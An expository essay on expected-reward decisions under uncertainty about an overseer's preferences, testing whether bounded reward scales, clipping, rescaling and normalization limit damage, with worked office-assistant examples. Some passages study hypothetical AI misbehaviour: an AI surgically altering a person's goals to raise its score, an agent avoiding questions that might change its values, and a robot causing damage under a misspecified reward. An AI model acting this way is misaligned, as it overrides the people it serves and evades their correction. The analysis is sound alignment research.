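# Do bounded reward scales contain the damage from uncertainty about what an overseer wants?

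## An agent unsure what its overseer wants

An AI system that acts on somebody's behalf rarely has a complete account of what that person wants. Instructions leave things out, and people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to their preferences. One response is to have the system consider several possible accounts, assign a probability to each, and pick the action that does best on average. A known weakness of this method is that a very unlikely account can determine what the system does if the stakes under that account are high enough. Designers often try to prevent this with a bounded reward scale, which has a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 and 1.

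The overseer is the person or body whose preferences the agent should serve. A hypothesis is one candidate account of what the overseer wants, written as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number (higher is better). The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it gives to that hypothesis being right. The expected reward of an option *a* is the sum of each hypothesis's credence times its reward:

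E(*a*) = p₁R₁(*a*) + p₂R₂(*a*) + … + pₙRₙ(*a*)

Here pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis *i* and Rᵢ(*a*) is the reward for option *a* if hypothesis *i* is right. The agent takes the option with the highest total.

Suppose an office asks an AI assistant to tidy a messy shared drive. The assistant gives credence 0.999 to Hypothesis 1, the obvious reading, on which the overseer wants the folders sorted. In that case, tidying is worth 1 and leaving everything alone is worth 0. The assistant gives the remaining 0.001 to Hypothesis 2, on which the current layout is valuable, perhaps because a court wants the files left exactly as they are. In that case, tidying is worth 0 and leaving everything alone is worth some number M.

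Tidying then has an expected reward of 0.999, and leaving the drive alone has 0.001 × M. If M is 10, leaving it alone has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the assistant tidies. At M = 999 the two options tie, and above that the assistant leaves the drive alone, although it is 99.9% sure that the overseer wants the mess gone. A smaller credence only raises the threshold, to 999,999 for a credence of one in a million. With a credence of exactly zero, the assistant would tidy whatever the value of M, but an agent that starts at zero and updates by Bayes's rule can never learn that the layout was precious.

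The arithmetic itself is reasonable. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But M is just a number in a formula, and nothing so far ties it to any fact about the overseer.

### Pascal's mugging

The worry is older than most of the work on learning rewards. Yudkowsky (2007) posed it in *Pascal's Mugging* as a problem for anyone designing an AI. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents made of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

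Yudkowsky's point is that under Solomonoff induction, a standard idealization of reasoning, the stakes of a threat can grow far faster than its probability falls. The prior probability of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest program that describes it. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few symbols to write, so making the threat astronomically worse barely lengthens the program. A person would dismiss the threat anyway, but an AI that ran strictly on this rule would have no basis outside the calculation for doing so.

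One natural reply is that such threats cancel out, since the stranger might just as well kill the people if you *do* pay. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and answered that unless the cancellation is exact, any small difference left over will dominate. The same goes for the shared drive. If M is 1,000,000 and we add a Hypothesis 3 on which tidying is worth a million, the assistant still leaves the drive alone if its credence in Hypothesis 2 exceeds its credence in Hypothesis 3 by slightly more than one in a million.

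Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with numbers small enough to check. Pascal first puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal reasonably declines, because he doubts that the man has 20,000 livres and his credence falls as the promise grows. The mugger then claims magical powers, and Pascal, pressed for a figure, puts the chance that the man both has them and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected surplus of nearly 100 days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he has already agreed that his utility is unbounded, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he has no aversion to risk.

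The assistant knows the facts about the drive but is unsure of the values, which is the reverse of Pascal's situation. The same formula applies, because both cases multiply a small probability by a large number. The problem can also arise without anyone acting maliciously. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* describes an AI that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour and could also operate on their brain. After the operation, the person would act as if pursuing a different reward, one on which a huge amount Ω is attainable. On any sensible reading, the surgery would have overridden what the person wanted, but a good Bayesian still leaves a probability ε that the new behaviour reflects a real preference. If ε × Ω exceeds what the AI expects from serving the person in the ordinary way, it operates.

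### When the sum has no value

A mugger needs one well-chosen hypothesis. What happens to an agent that considers every hypothesis a computer could express? de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that its expected utilities can fail to exist. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and the agent has seen its output for finitely many inputs.
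- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits those observations, and some positive computable function sets a floor under the probabilities.
- The agent's utility function, defined on the outputs, is unbounded, and its absolute value never drops below some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions the expected utility of any untried input is undefined, because the series that defines it does not converge. The proof uses an idea from the Busy Beaver numbers, which measure how large an output short programs can produce. The largest output among the first *n* programs exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many *n*. De Blanc constructs environments that agree with everything the agent has seen and whose utility grows at that pace. Their probabilities can't shrink fast enough to offset this growth, because a computable function bounds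 them from below. So infinitely many terms of the series, each a probability times a utility, are at least 1 in absolute value.

In a toy version, the hypotheses have credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and stakes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Credence times stake is 1 for every hypothesis, so the total grows without limit.

In this setting, then, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly and judge whole sequences of perceptions. If utility has no upper bound, the expected utility of any computable policy is infinite or undefined, and if it also has no lower bound, the expected utility is undefined. To avoid this, de Blanc lists some options: let utility depend on something other than perceptions, use an uncomputable utility function,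 or consider fewer environments. De Blanc adds that the "simplest approach may be to use a bounded utility function."

AIXI is an idealized agent that considers all computable environments and maximizes expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to general continuous utility functions and proves that optimal policies exist. The result is consistent with de Blanc's because the agent's actions and perceptions come from finite alphabets, and any continuous function over infinite histories of such actions and perceptions is bounded.

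The theorem supports bounded reward scales less than it may seem to, because it addresses whether expected utility converges, not whether an unlikely hypothesis dominates the decision. The shared drive example has only two hypotheses, both with finite rewards, so its expected utility is defined even without a bound. A bound of any size guarantees convergence, but whether it prevents an unlikely hypothesis from dominating depends on its size. A utility function with a ceiling of one trillion satisfies de Blanc's condition, yet it allows M to be 1,000,000, and at that value the assistant still leaves the drive alone.

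### Value learning and assistance games

AI theorists first used uncertainty about preferences to address the difficulty of writing values down correctly in advance. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that an agent should learn its values instead. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the decision rule. The agent weights each candidate utility function by the probability that it is correct, adds them up, and averages over the ways the world might turn out. This is the formula above with uncertainty about the world included.

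Armstrong's "Cake or Death" example doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. An agent is split 50–50 on whether baking cakes or killing people is the right thing to do, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The cake scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Because the credences are equal, the agent acts on the hypothesis that offers more units. This difference in units can also distort learning. If the agent foresees that its programmers would answer "cake", it expects 1 from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong removes that motive by requiring that no action can change the agent's expected credence in any utility function, whatever other facts it conditions on. This requirement doesn't remove the three-to-one weighting when the agent is really uncertain.

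In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled learning what a human wants as a game between the human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the game this way: both players start with a shared prior over the human's reward function, the human then observes the function, and both act to maximize it. Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach. One offshoot, the off-switch game, models when a robot's uncertainty about the reward gives it a reason to let a person switch it off.

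"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves in its second theorem that once the learning phase is over and the robot acts alone, its best policy is to maximize the mean reward under its belief. In the paper's example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples, with weight θ on paperclips and 1 − θ on staples. The human makes two staples, so the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and acts as if it were the mean, 1/6. The robot can make 50 of each item or 90 of one. The mix scores 50 and 90 staples score 75, so it makes staples.

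The example behaves well because θ is a trade-off between two goods, and no value of θ makes the stakes a million times higher than another value does. The general definition allows the reward to be any real number. If a robot's belief includes one reward function with enormous values, that function pulls the mean towards it, as happens with the shared drive. Some later theory fixes the scale at the outset. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, uses a reward between 0 and 1 whatever the human's preferences are.

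A deeper objection is that the right hypothesis may not exist. Assistance games assume that the human has a utility function, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that doubt about which function a person has is different from doubt about whether the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, no single utility function represents them, and the agent divides all its credence among wrong hypotheses.

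### Four things called bounding

"Bounding" can mean at least four different operations, and a guarantee for one doesn't carry over to the others. To show how they differ, we keep M at 1,000,000 and give the assistant another option, archiving the oldest files, which is worth 500,000 under Hypothesis 2.

To say that the overseer's values are bounded is to claim that nothing could matter to this person beyond a certain amount. If the claim is true and M lies over the limit, Hypothesis 2 is false and the assistant can safely drop it. But the claim might be wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether a tiny chance of a vast good can outweigh a certain but modest one. Some researchers want the opposite of a bound in places. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that obeying a shutdown instruction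 should count for infinitely more than finishing a task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh disobedience.

Clipping replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit itself, which requires no assumption about anyone's values. With a limit of 1, leaving the drive alone and archiving the old files both score 1 under Hypothesis 2, so the assistant can no longer tell which is better under that hypothesis.

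Rescaling divides each hypothesis's rewards by their own range, so on Hypothesis 2 leaving the drive alone still scores higher than archiving, 1 against 0.5. However, rescaling also exaggerates differences on hypotheses where very little is at stake. If the best option beats the worst by only 0.01, the gap becomes 1.

Another option is to leave M at a million and limit how the agent chooses. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a reference set of fairly safe actions. An action with an extremely high score gets no more of a boost than any other action in that fraction.

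### Influence and damage

All four moves can reduce how much an unlikely hypothesis affects the agent's choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, Hypothesis 2 can add at most 0.001 to the case for leaving the drive alone. That limits the hypothesis's influence, measured in the agent's own units. Damage is the loss by the standard of what the overseer actually wants, and research on assistance mostly measures this loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues score a robot by its regret, the true reward it could have collected minus the true reward it did collect. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers misspecified the reward. The equipment stays broken even if they correct the reward function immediately.

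Influence and damage can be completely unrelated. The figures below show the damage in the shared-drive case when M is 1,000,000, in units where a wanted tidy-up is worth 1.

| Reward scale | What the assistant does | Damage if Hypothesis 1 is true | Damage if Hypothesis 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Leaves the drive alone | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded, 0 to 1 | Tidies | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Without a bound, Hypothesis 2 completely determines the choice, and the worst result is an untidy drive. With the bound, Hypothesis 2 has negligible influence, and the worst result is a million times worse. Weighted by the assistant's own credences, the expected damage is 0.999 without the bound and 1,000 with it. So if M accurately measures what the overseer would lose, the bound makes things worse. The bound is justified only if there is reason to distrust M or the 0.001 credence that multiplies it.

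## How far a bound limits an unlikely hypothesis

If the designers do distrust M and put every hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 1, the assistant tidies the drive. A few lines of algebra show how much protection a bounded scale gives in general and which conditions that protection depends on.

### The influence bound

Let U(*a*) be the reward of option *a* on the unlikely hypothesis, which has credence ε. Let L(*a*) be the average reward of *a* on all the other hypotheses, weighted by their credences. The expected reward is then

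E(*a*) = (1 − ε)L(*a*) + εU(*a*)

Statisticians use the same kind of mixture to check how fragile a conclusion is. Watson and Holmes (2014) describe it as the ε-contamination model in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*. An analyst gives weight 1 − ε to a best-guess distribution and weight ε to a second distribution, then varies the second to see how much the conclusion changes.

Let B be the width of the reward scale, its highest value minus its lowest. Suppose option *a* has the highest average reward under the other hypotheses, but the agent picks *b*.

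1. The difference in expected reward is E(*b*) − E(*a*) = ε(U(*b*) − U(*a*)) − (1 − ε)(L(*a*) − L(*b*)).
2. Both U(*b*) and U(*a*) lie on the scale, so they differ by at most B. The unlikely hypothesis therefore adds at most εB to the case for *b*. This is its influence bound.
3. The agent picks *b* only if E(*b*) is at least E(*a*), so (1 − ε)(L(*a*) − L(*b*)) is at most εB.
4. Dividing by 1 − ε shows that L(*a*) − L(*b*) is at most εB/(1 − ε).

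The last line limits how much the agent gives up, as measured by the other hypotheses, when an unlikely one changes its choice. With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the limit is 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001001. It holds for any number of options and is as tight as it can be. For example, if one option is 0.001 worse than another on L, but is at the top of the scale on U while the other is at the bottom, the agent takes the option that is worse on L, because 0.999 × 0.001 is slightly less than 0.001.

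On Hypothesis 1, tidying the shared drive beats leaving it alone by 1, about a thousand times the limit. Once the scale is capped at 1, no value of M can change the choice. Rearranging step 3 shows that an unlikely hypothesis can overturn a difference of *g* only if its credence is at least *g*/(*g* + B), which is 1/2 for the shared drive.

The scale needs a minimum as well as a maximum. If rewards had no minimum, a hypothesis that tidying is worth minus a million would have the same effect as a hypothesis that leaving the drive alone is worth a million.

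The same arithmetic applies to decisions under moral uncertainty, with rival moral theories in place of hypotheses about an overseer. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) considers an agent choosing between two options, Φ and Ψ. The agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which Φ scores 10 and Ψ scores 5, and credence 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, on which Φ scores 5 and Ψ scores 1,000,000. The expected scores are about 10 for Φ and 15 for Ψ, so the agent chooses Ψ. Baker then passes each score *x* through the function 100·tanh(*x*/100), an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −100 and 100. The million becomes 100, the 10 becomes 9.97, and the 5s barely change. The expected scores are now about 9.97 for Φ and 5 for Ψ, so the agent chooses Φ. Because the new scale is 200 points wide, the fanatical theory can shift the difference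 in expected scores by at most 0.002, while the options are almost 5 points apart on the moderate theory.

The guarantee limits the average loss across the other hypotheses, but the loss under any one of them can be much larger. Suppose two hypotheses share the remaining 0.999 of credence equally. Under the first, *a* beats *b* by 1, and under the second, *b* beats *a* by 0.999. On average *a* is better by only 0.0005, so a third hypothesis with credence 0.001 can change the agent's choice from *a* to *b*. If the first hypothesis is right, the overseer then loses the full width of the scale. Without the third hypothesis, the agent would have chosen *a* and run almost the same risk, because the overseer would lose 0.999 if the second hypothesis were right.

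### When the agent learns as it acts

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues proved a related limit in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) for an agent that makes a series of choices. At the start, the agent doesn't know the average reward of each action. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that at every step it draws one possible set of averages at random from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest average in that draw.

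An agent that starts with the wrong beliefs gets a total expected reward within 2H² × TV × B of what it would have got with the right ones. H is the number of steps, and because it is squared, the limit weakens quickly as tasks get longer. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of beliefs give to the same event. Mixing a hypothesis with credence ε into otherwise correct beliefs gives a TV of at most ε, so the limit for a single step is 2εB, about twice the one above.

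B in this result is the width of the range of rewards possible under the *correct* beliefs. Rewards under a mistaken hypothesis can be arbitrarily large, because the agent uses each draw only to find the best action and ignores how much better it is. If the shared-drive assistant used Thompson sampling, it would leave the drive alone about one time in a thousand, whether M was 10 or a million.

How the agent chooses therefore matters as much as the reward scale. Simchowitz and colleagues mention an algorithm that takes a particular action whenever its beliefs give any probability to that action being best. Such an agent takes the action whether that probability is one in a trillion or one, so bounding rewards doesn't help. If an agent instead maximizes expected reward, a tiny change in its beliefs can also switch its choice completely, but on a bounded scale this happens only when the options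 were nearly tied.

### Unlikely hypotheses that agree

The limit of 0.001 applies to each hypothesis separately. An office might want its drive left alone for many reasons, such as a court order, an audit, scripts that rely on the current folder paths, or a colleague who knows where everything is. Suppose the assistant treats 600 such reasons as separate hypotheses, each with a credence of 0.001, and gives the remaining 0.4 to the obvious reading. Leaving the drive alone then wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although none of the 600 hypotheses shifts the comparison by more than 0.001.

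The limit depends on δ, the total credence in all the hypotheses on which *b* beats *a*. Together these hypotheses can shift the comparison by up to δB, and the loss as judged by the remaining hypotheses is at most δB/(1 − δ). When δ reaches 1/2, this limit equals B, which is already the largest loss the bounded scale allows.

An assistant that is 60% sure somebody needs the files where they are should leave them there, even if that 60% is spread across many unlikely hypotheses. So a designer learns very little from knowing that no single hypothesis has a credence above 0.001, because that depends on how finely the designer has divided them. Splitting one hypothesis into ten equally likely variants cuts the bound on each one's influence to a tenth without changing the decision.

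The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the same difficulty for the rule of acting on whichever moral theory has the most credence. If theories count as different whenever they could disagree, a person may spread their credence over a vast number of near-identical ones, and even the most credible one may have less than 1%. Ignoring every hypothesis below some threshold causes a similar problem. With a threshold of 1%, the assistant would ignore all 600 reasons and tidy, whereas with a bounded scale it would at least add them up.

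Hypotheses can also rank all options the same way but differ in the stakes, with one multiplying every score in the other by some number. Baker calls such versions of a theory amplifications. The usual grounds for comparing theories, such as their verdicts, explanations and simplicity, can't distinguish a theory from its amplifications. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so nobody can infer the multiplier from a person's behaviour. They call this unproblematic, which is right for a single reward function, but the multiplier matters once an agent averages several.

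A bound helps most with amplifications. The assistant might divide its credence of 0.001 among versions of Hypothesis 2 with M at 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and might not learn which is right even after watching the overseer for years. Without a bound, the version with M at 1,000,000 dominates the calculation unless its credence is tiny. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the drive alone is worth at most 1 under every version, so together the versions add at most 0.001 to the expected value of leaving it alone.

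### A bound the agent can doubt

All of this assumes that every hypothesis is on the bounded scale. Baker doesn't think every credible moral theory is bounded to begin with. Under total welfarism, for example, each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, so an agent that gives this theory any credence has an unbounded theory in its calculation. The tanh function addresses this by squashing the scores from any theory into a bounded range.

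Baker then raises a harder objection, that an agent that takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether squashing is correct. If it treats that as one more question to average over, the problem comes back. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the scale should stop at 1 and gives 1% to the view that the raw figures should count. With M at 1,000,000, the raw figures add 0.01 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to the value of leaving the drive alone, while tidying is still worth only 0.999.

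Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a general version of this conclusion. They use "recklessness" to mean nearly the same thing as fanaticism. They argue that if an agent handles uncertainty about values by maximizing expected utility, any credence at all in recklessness makes the agent reckless.

Uncertainty about the bound itself is a puzzle for a person, but a designer can avoid it in an agent by writing the reward scale into the agent's decision rule. The agent then never treats the bound as uncertain, so it can't discover that the bound was a mistake.

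### The width of the scale

Any finite bound satisfies de Blanc's theorem, but how much protection it gives depends on how wide the scale is compared with the differences that ordinary decisions turn on. If the everyday difference between a good option and a bad one is 1, the formula *g*/(*g* + B) gives these thresholds:

| Width of the scale | Credence needed to overturn a difference of 1 |
|---|---|
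| 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/11 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,001 |

On a reward scale 1,000 wide, a hypothesis with probability 0.001 is enough to change the decision. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives an example with a much larger cap, 20 billion, in which a mugger asks an agent for 20. In this example, the agent counts any offer above the cap as worth zero, so it refuses a promise of 100 quadrillion. It accepts a promise of exactly 20 billion if it thinks the chance of payment is better than one in a billion.

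The scale can't be as narrow as possible, because it also has to leave room for outcomes that matter more than an everyday decision. To protect differences of size 1 from hypotheses with a total credence of up to 0.001, the width can be at most 999. The worst outcome on the scale can then be only 999 times as important as an untidy drive. Permanently deleting a company's only copy of its accounts is plausibly worse than that, and so are many other things an AI system might do by accident. The designers can either widen the scale, which lets less likely hypotheses override everyday decisions, or score every outcome beyond the limit at or near the limit.

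*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an extreme case of too low a limit. An immortal agent that could value at most 20 billion units of pleasure might live happily for a million years, reach the limit, and then stop moving and starve, because no further action would be worth anything to it. It also points out that a limit chosen for an agent today may be wrong after the agent is upgraded or the population it serves grows.

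### Where the credences come from

A bound limits how much reward can be at stake if a hypothesis is true, but not how likely the assistant thinks the hypothesis is. If the assistant misreads an old email and becomes 60% sure that a court wants the files untouched, it will leave the drive alone on any scale. A manipulator can sway an unbounded agent just by describing enormous stakes, but if the agent's scale runs from 0 to 1, someone who wants the drive left alone has to make the story believable, perhaps by planting a forged court notice in one of the folders.

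A modest error in the credence changes the loss the agent will accept roughly in proportion. If the credence of 0.001 should have been 0.0001, the agent may accept a loss about ten times larger than it should. Nobody can estimate credences that small with much confidence. Watson and Holmes quote Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, on the "aura of vagueness" around many such judgements.

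Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to expect large errors. An agent that infers what a person wants from their behaviour has to guess both the person's reward function and their planner, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because for every sensible account of a person there is another, about equally simple, in which they want exactly the opposite and are exactly wrong about how to get it.

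In their poker example, Alice calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. Both reward functions explain the call, and they are exact negatives of each other.

The rewards in their paper are bounded between −1 and 1, but an agent that gave equal credence to a reward function and its negative would still have ε = 1/2, and the guarantee would be empty. They also cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if an agent knows nothing about which bounded reward function is right, then whatever it does, its regret on some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. The low credence that makes the influence bound useful has to rest on assumptions about what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative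 assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them.

### Saturation

Even with sound credences and a sensible width, an unlikely hypothesis can determine the choice between options near the top of the scale. Suppose the likely hypothesis, with credence 0.999, gives one option a score of 0.9999 and another 0.9990. Weighted by credence, the first option's advantage is 0.999 × 0.0009, which is just under 0.0009. An unlikely hypothesis with credence 0.001 can add up to 0.001 to the case for the second option, which is enough to outweigh that advantage.

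The guarantee still holds, because the agent has given up 0.0009, which is less than 0.001001. The loss in true value depends on how the designers turned true value into a score. Suppose they used *v*/(*v* + 1), where *v* is the true value. This function rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it. A score of 0.9999 then means a true value of 9,999, and a score of 0.9990 means 999, so the agent has lost nine-tenths of the value the overseer could have had.

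The following figures show the largest true loss that fits within a score loss of 0.001001, for options of increasing value:

| True value of the best option | Score | Largest true loss the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 500 |
| 9,999 | 0.9999 | 9,092 |

The agent can lose less than half a percent of the value at stake at the low end and over 90% at the high end. The bottom row of the last column has no largest number because every value above 999 lies within 0.001 of the ceiling.

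Baker's tanh function flattens much faster. If two options are worth 100,000 and 10,000 under the same theory, their squashed scores differ by less than 10⁻⁸⁴. A computer using the usual 16 digits of precision would treat them as equal. With exact arithmetic, a rival theory with a credence of 10⁻⁸⁰ could still overturn the choice. So near the ceiling, a bounded agent can be as sensitive to absurd hypotheses as an unbounded one. The bound limits the rival theory's stakes, but it also shrinks the differences they are weighed against to almost nothing.

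Saturation also distorts choices between hypotheses that are both quite likely. In another of Baker's cases, an agent has credence 0.49 in a theory on which Φ is worth 100,000 and Ψ nothing, and 0.51 in a theory on which Ψ is worth 10,000 and Φ nothing. Before squashing, Φ has the higher expected value, at 49,000 to Ψ's 5,100. After squashing, both large numbers become 100, and Ψ has the higher expected value, at 51 to 49. A different function could fix this case, as Baker notes, but any bounded function distorts some choices in the same way. The same flattening leads to timidity, which means passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

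How close an agent is to the ceiling may have nothing to do with the decision it faces. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If value has an upper limit and enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, doing so would add almost no value. They find that hard to believe, and it would also be odd for an AI system's decisions to depend on such unrelated facts. If the assistant scored the overall state of the office, a very good year would push the score of every option towards 1, and small credences would start to determine decisions that they couldn't have affected the year before.

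The designers could instead score only the change each action makes. But then the score depends on how the assistant divides up its work. On the scale *v*/(*v* + 1), ten separate improvements worth 1 each score 5 in total, while a single improvement worth 10 scores 0.91.

### From score loss to damage

The guarantee limits damage only if a small loss of score always means a small loss of true value. More exactly, there must be some number *k* such that, for any switch from one option to another, the overseer's loss of true value is at most *k* times the loss of score. If the unlikely hypothesis is false, the damage averaged over the other hypotheses is then at most *k*εB/(1 − ε).

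Clipping fails this test beyond the clipping limit, where the true loss can be any size while the score loss is zero. The function *v*/(*v* + 1) passes if true values stay in a modest range. If sure outcomes are worth between 0 and 9, *k* is at most 100, so the damage is at most about 0.1. If values can reach 999, *k* is a million, and the bound on the damage is more than the agent could lose.

Gambles make the test stricter. The function gives a sure 9 a score of 0.9, and an even chance of 0 or 1,000 a score of just under 0.5. An agent that takes the sure 9 gives up 491 in expected true value but gets the higher score. If the options can include any gamble, the only scale that passes is a straight line, on which a unit of score stands for the same amount of true value everywhere. That amount must also be the same for each of the likely hypotheses, or a gain on one could outweigh a much larger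 loss of true value on another in the score. The hypotheses therefore need a common scale.

If scores are a linear function of true value, the width of the scale doesn't affect the limit on damage. Suppose the true values on the likely hypotheses cover a range W, from the worst option to the best, and the designers shrink or stretch that range to fit a scale of width B. Each unit of score is then worth W/B, so the limit on damage is (W/B) × εB/(1 − ε), which simplifies to εW/(1 − ε) and doesn't depend on B. Replacing a scale from 0 to 1,000 with a scale from 0 to 1 makes the limit on score loss a thousand times smaller but doesn't change the limit on damage to the overseer.

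The bound removes M from the limit as well, so the limit depends only on how much is at stake on the likely hypotheses. For the shared drive, W is 1, so the damage is at most 0.001001 if Hypothesis 2 is false. If W were a million, the damage to the overseer at the same credence of 0.001 could reach about 1,001.

No choice of *k* helps with a loss that the score doesn't count. Armstrong and Mindermann return to the AI that can operate on a person's brain, this time with bounded rewards. Because the AI can choose which new goal to install, it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and hardly interferes with the old goal.

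In an example where total scores run from 0 to 1, leaving the person alone scores 0.6. Operating to install the new goal scores 0.5998 by the person's original preferences and 1 by the new goal. If the AI assigns probability 0.001 to the new goal being what the person really wants, operating has an expected score of 0.999 × 0.5998 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.6002, so the AI operates. Under the likely hypothesis, the loss is 0.0002, well within the guarantee. If the person wasn't fully rational to begin with, the AI can gain by operating even without the unlikely hypothesis, because it can make them pursue their original goals perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", so the operation itself doesn't lower the score.

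## Putting rival hypotheses on one scale

A limit on the width of a reward scale means little until the designers have settled how large a unit is on each hypothesis, and a person's preferences don't determine that size. In economics, a utility function represents someone's preferences over options and gambles. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant produces a function that represents exactly the same preferences. So, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, we can't determine from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka.

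Adding a constant to all the rewards on one hypothesis doesn't change the agent's choices, because it changes the expected reward of every option by the same amount. Multiplying those rewards can change its choices, and doubling them has the same effect as doubling the odds the agent gives to that hypothesis. So designers who put every hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 1 are also choosing how much weight each hypothesis gets relative to the others, even if they don't mean to.

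Leaving the hypotheses' scales unadjusted is also a choice about how to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. If the two theories' units match in a world with one person, the total theory determines almost every real decision about population, because a population of billions multiplies the total but not the average. If the units match in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory determines almost all of these decisions instead.

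Normalization picks the units by a rule, dividing the rewards on each hypothesis by some statistic of those rewards, such as their range. This has the clear advantage of giving the same scores to amplifications, which differ only by a multiplier. But removing the multiplier can also remove information the agent needs.

### The only copy

Suppose the office assistant is deciding whether to delete a file. It gives credence 0.9 to the clutter hypothesis, on which the file is junk and deleting it is better than keeping it by 1 unit. It gives the remaining 0.1 to the only-copy hypothesis, on which the overseer needs the file, no other copy exists, and deleting it loses 1,000 of the same units. If keeping the file scores 0, deleting it has an expected reward of

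0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1

so the assistant keeps the file. Now put each hypothesis on its own scale from 0 to 1. Deleting scores 1 on the clutter hypothesis and 0 on the only-copy hypothesis, and keeping scores the reverse. Deleting wins by 0.9 to 0.1. By the assistant's own credences, the expected damage from deleting the file is 100, against 0.9 from keeping it.

Raising the loss from 1,000 to a million doesn't change the agent's choice. With two options, each hypothesis has a single gap between the better option and the worse one, and rescaling makes all the gaps equal. The choice then depends only on which option each hypothesis favors and how much credence the hypothesis has, so the agent takes a majority vote weighted by credence. Every method in the next table gives this result, because with two options each method divides by something proportional to the gap.

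The same rescaling protected the assistant from an absurd value of M in the shared-drive case. It discards the stakes whether a mugger invented them or the overseer would really suffer the loss. The influence bound still holds here, since the only-copy hypothesis shifts the comparison by no more than 0.1. But the condition for turning a score loss into a limit on damage fails, because one unit of score stands for 1 unit of true value on the clutter hypothesis and 1,000 on the only-copy hypothesis, and a credence of 0.1 is too high to ignore.

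### What each method equalizes

The choice of statistic matters once the agent has more than two options. In the formulas below, R is the reward function under one hypothesis, and μ is its average over the agent's options. The average weights all options equally unless the designers choose other weights.

| Method | Divide R by | What it makes equal across hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | max R − min R | The gap between the best and worst options |
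| Mean-max | max R − μ | The gain from choosing the best option instead of a random one |
| Variance | √(average of (R(*a*) − μ)²) | The standard deviation of the rewards |
| Mean difference | average of \|R(*a*) − R(*b*)\| | The typical gap between two options drawn at random |

If a hypothesis ranks all options equally, the statistic is zero and there is nothing to normalize, but such a hypothesis doesn't affect the choice anyway.

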